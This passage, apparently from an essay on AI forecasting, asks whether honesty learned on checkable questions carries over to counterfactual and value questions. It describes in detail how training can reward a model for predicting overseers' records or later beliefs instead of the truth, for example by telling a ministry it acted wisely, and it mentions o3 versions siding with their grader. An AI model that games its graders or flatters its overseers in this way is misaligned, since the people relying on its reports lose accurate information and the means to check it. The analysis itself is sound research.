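|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected, full | Wheat | Full | 95% | 95% |
| Inspected, empty | Nothing | Empty | 5% | 5% |
| Photographed, full | Wheat | Full | 95% | 95% |
| Photographed, staged | Almost nothing | Full | 5% | 95% |

The two models have identical records on inspected warehouses, and inspecting another 100,000 of the same kind would not distinguish them. They differ only on the staged warehouses, where the ministry will never learn which model was right.

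Scoring can even favour the model that predicts the records over the truthful one. Suppose the ministry's training set has 1,000 warehouses, including 20 staged ones that it recorded as full. On each staged warehouse, the truthful model has a Brier score of 0.9025 and the record-predicting model has 0.0025. The record-predicting model's average score over the whole set is therefore better by 0.018, so training would push the system towards it.

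When the official asks whether bread would have been cheaper last winter, there is no record of the answer. A truthful model would give its best estimate, but a model that had learned to predict records might give the conclusion that the ministry's own review would probably reach, which could well be that the ministry had acted wisely.

The same difficulty is clearer with questions of value. A developer could make "is it fair to outbid poorer countries?" checkable by asking what the official the model advises will think in five years. But this rewards the model for predicting the official's later opinion, which its own advice may have shaped.

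### Reasons to expect honesty to carry over

One hopeful argument is that telling the truth may be a simpler rule to learn than predicting the record. A model has to work out what is in a warehouse to forecast well, and reporting that takes one more step. Predicting the record also requires modeling the photographs and the person looking at them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that the reverse could be true for a very capable system, which might represent the world in terms that are hard to translate into ordinary language but already have a good model of what people believe. Language models get plenty of practice at modeling people's beliefs because they learn largely by predicting what people write. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment on o3, later versions also sided more often with their grader than with their users or developers.

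Random checks provide a stronger reason for hope. If the ministry might send inspectors to any photographed warehouse and scores the model on what they find, a model that predicts how much grain is there will score better than one that predicts what the photographs show. But this works only for questions that somebody could check with enough effort. Inspectors cannot check what would have happened that winter if the ministry had bought grain early. A model can recognise such a question from the words "would have been", so its accuracy on checkable questions does not show how it will answer this kind.

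Simulated worlds help a little because they can store facts that no player can see. Freeciv, for example, records how aggressive each civilization is, and a developer could train a model to report such facts truthfully even when a player's view suggested otherwise. Li and colleagues found that models were poor at inferring these hidden facts, but their experiment gave the models no reason to hide what they knew. It is also uncertain whether honesty learned in a game would extend to work in a ministry.

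### Weak teachers and easy questions

Other experiments have tested whether a model can learn the right rule from imperfect or limited supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than the weaker model. On standard language tests, adjusting the training to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers closed nearly 80% of the gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. In the peer-prediction experiments by Qiu and colleagues, using a far smaller model as scorer also recovered most of a model's lost accuracy.

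In these experiments the student did not simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, as a record-predicting model would. But Burns and colleagues cautioned that a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. Human mistakes appear throughout the text that language models learn from, so they could be much easier for a future model to predict.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions usually improved on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as models trained on hard questions. This supports training the official's system on questions that take little time or effort to check, then using it on questions of the same kind that take more.

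All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure the results. They show that a model can apply what it knows beyond the cases its teacher could grade. None tested a model that had something to gain from misleading its teacher. Hard science questions are also much more similar to easy ones than to questions about fairness.

### How much trust to carry over

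If a system has an excellent record on export bans, the evidence supports less trust in its answers with each step down this list.

| Kind of question | Evidence | How far the record should count |
|---|---|---|
| Another public event within months | Live tournaments against skilled people | Almost fully |
| A new subject or format with prompt answers | Better calibration carried over to unrelated tests, but skill did not always carry over between formats | Substantially, after a trial on the new kind of question |
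| What will happen if the ministry buys early | AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in about 2025 | Partly, until a newer test is available |
| Slow political change over 5 to 25 years | People beat simple rules on a few dozen questions, with no comparable test of AI | A little |
| What buying early will cause | In a game, models usually beat chance on direction but were worse on size than assuming no effect | A little for the direction, hardly at all for the size |
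| Rapid growth that may stop, or AI progress | More capable models often did worse on long-range growth, and forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI | Hardly at all without a record on that subject |
| A rare catastrophe | Tournaments mostly avoided such questions, and one event could reverse the rankings | Hardly at all |
| What would have happened, or a minister's private motives | Only simulated worlds supply answers, and a truthful model may have the same record as one that predicts what people will believe | Hardly at all |
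| Whether a policy is fair | No outcome could settle it | Only for the factual claims in the answer |
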